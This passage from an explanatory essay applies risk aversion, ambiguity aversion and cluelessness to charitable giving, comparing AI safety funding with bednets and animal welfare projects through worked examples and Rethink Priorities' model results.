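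A donor who dislikes unknown odds can also be thinking about either the world or herself. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. The odds that bednets work are like those of the first urn, and the odds that AI research works are like those of the second, so a dislike of unknown odds seems to favour bednets.

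Greaves and MacAskill answer that we already face unknown odds, because nobody knows how likely extinction is. Suppose you will win $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls is red. Adding a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black guarantees that you win $100, even though the added bet has unknown odds by itself. Work to prevent extinction might similarly leave the future no more uncertain than before. They also think that disliking unknown odds is irrational, which some philosophers deny.

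*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that an aversion to risk or to unknown odds can be a good reason to give to several charities instead of only the most promising one. Both are separate from the moral uncertainty behind worldview diversification.

### When caution counts against survival

The aim of avoiding the worst outcome supports preventing extinction only if extinction is the worst outcome. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that it isn't, because a long future could contain enormous suffering. Making humanity more likely to survive also makes such a future more likely, so a sufficiently cautious person might prefer to hasten extinction.

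Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 10% chance of a wonderful future worth 1,000 and a 5% chance of a terrible one worth −1,000. Otherwise its future is worth about the same as extinction, which we set at zero. A programme raises the chance of survival from 95% to 96%. The expected value rises from 47.5 to 48, but with r(p) = p² the weighted value falls from −83.7 to −84.5. It falls because the rule gives almost double weight to the extra chance of a terrible future and only about a fifth of the normal weight to the extra chance of a wonderful one.

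Pettigrew adds that people who choose on behalf of others should be cautious even if they don't mind risks themselves. Without this claim, a longtermist could reply that she isn't risk-averse.

The result depends heavily on the chances of each kind of future. If the wonderful future has a 70% chance and the terrible one still has 5%, the same rule favours the programme. The argument is also limited to work that makes survival more likely without improving the future. Much AI safety work aims to prevent a permanent dictatorship or a takeover by systems with bad goals, which would make a terrible future less likely. A cautious donor has more reason than a risk-neutral one to fund such work.

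### Rethink Priorities' results

Rethink Priorities modelled these attitudes for nine projects, four of them on existential risk. Those four are a riskier and a less risky project, each modelled once with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. The riskier project would do more good in expectation, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

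The table gives some of the results as orders of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Making a difference | Disliking unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, riskier, long effect | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
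| Existential risk, safer, long effect | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Existential risk, riskier, short effect | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Existential risk, safer, short effect | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns for the three attitudes use moderate aversion to the worst outcomes, moderate difference-making risk aversion, and the stronger of two levels of dislike for unknown odds. Work on existential risk with long-lasting effects keeps its lead if the donor wants to avoid the worst outcomes. If she strongly dislikes unknown odds, the riskier versions of this work become harmful, while the safer ones do well. If she wants to make a difference, all four versions become worse than doing nothing. Only the animal projects and nets have positive scores in every column.

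Fairly mild risk aversion is enough to produce the negative scores. Someone who maximises expected value is indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Under Rethink Priorities' main difference-making model, someone who would need at least a 3% chance to take that gamble should fund none of the existential risk projects.

In the billion-dollar example, if the donor's attitude to risk amounts to raising the probability to a power, a one-in-100,000 chance of success counts as about one in 3.7 million. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the programme still beats nets by about 150 to one. But the same attitude gives extra weight to any chance of causing the catastrophe. If the programme is even a fiftieth as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, doing nothing is better under this rule. For this donor, evidence that a project can't backfire therefore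 matters far more than a higher estimate of the lives at stake.

These rules also change the ranking within a single cause. In the model, a campaign for road safety laws does about as much good in expectation as nets, but it has only a 24% chance of success. Low to moderate aversion to having no impact cuts the campaign's value relative to nets by at least half.

Many of the model's inputs are guesses, and it leaves out diminishing returns, so it is better evidence of how much the choice of rule matters than of the value of any project. Rethink Priorities plans to keep calculating expected value, but also to check its options against risk-averse rules and look for options that do well under several rules. Its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among global health, animals and catastrophic risks, also takes attitudes to risk into account.

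### When we can't say whether an action helps

We can't apply any of these rules without some idea of whether the money does more good than harm. In 2016 Greaves distinguished two situations in which we have no such idea. In the first, a man helps a stranger across the road and delays a few cars. The delay changes when some couples conceive, and so who is born, and one of the descendants may be a tyrant. But the man has no reason to think a tyrant is more likely if he helps than if he walks on, so the two possibilities cancel out and he can help the stranger.

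Greaves called this simple cluelessness and thought it harmless. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and can't tell how to weigh them. Economic growth from bednets may help later generations or bring dangerous technology sooner, and AI safety research may prevent a catastrophe or hasten one. These possibilities don't cancel, because we have no reason to treat them as equally likely or equally important.

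Some philosophers think a person in this position should use a range of probabilities rather than a single one, and prefer one option only if it is better on every probability in the range. In a 2021 paper, Andreas Mogensen applied this rule to a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds malaria nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets clearly do more good in the short run. But if their long-run effects could be very good or very bad, a person who cares equally about all future people may be unable to say that giving to nets is better.

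To apply this to the billion-dollar example, suppose the donor thinks the AI programme could lower the risk of extinction by as much as one in 100,000 or raise it by as much as one in a million. With 10¹⁴ future lives, its expected effect ranges from 100 million lives lost to a billion saved. Nets save 180,000, ignoring long-run effects. That figure falls within the range, so she can't rank the two options. To prefer the AI programme, she would have to rule out any increase in risk and any reduction smaller than about one in 550 million.

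Raising the number of lives at stake to 10²⁴ multiplies both ends of the range by ten billion, and she still can't rank the options. In the ordinary calculation, a larger future strengthens the case for AI work, but here it only makes it worse to be wrong about whether the work helps.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that funding AI safety differs from helping a stranger across the road because people do the research in order to make AI safer. They think it would be too pessimistic to say that the research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They accept that someone may be unaware of the most important considerations. A medieval longtermist, for example, might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity by force, without ever thinking of science. They answer that we can allow for possibilities we haven't thought of, and that it is still rational to act on our best assessment.

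They also think reducing AI risk would save more lives per dollar than bed nets even if the estimates were much lower. Suppose 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. Then $100 spent on reducing the risk saves 0.001 lives, fewer than $100 spent on nets. They consider this combination of figures unreasonable as a single estimate and, with less confidence, doubt that it belongs even in a reasonable range.

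This is a good answer to someone who thinks that AI work may do very little, but it is less convincing if she thinks the work may do harm, because her range of estimates then includes negative values. A donor can reject Yudkowsky's general pessimism about safety work and still be unable to rule out harm from a particular project. She could narrow the range by funding research into which kinds of safety work speed up AI.

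Cluelessness doesn't give her a reason to choose nets, since their effects on the far future are just as hard to judge. If she ignores those effects for both options, her choice is close to the common-sense case, where the answer depends on whether the risk from AI is nearer to 0.1% or 5%. Longtermists would object that she has left out nearly everyone her choice could affect. But if Mogensen's argument is right, she may be unable to rank the two options once she counts those people.
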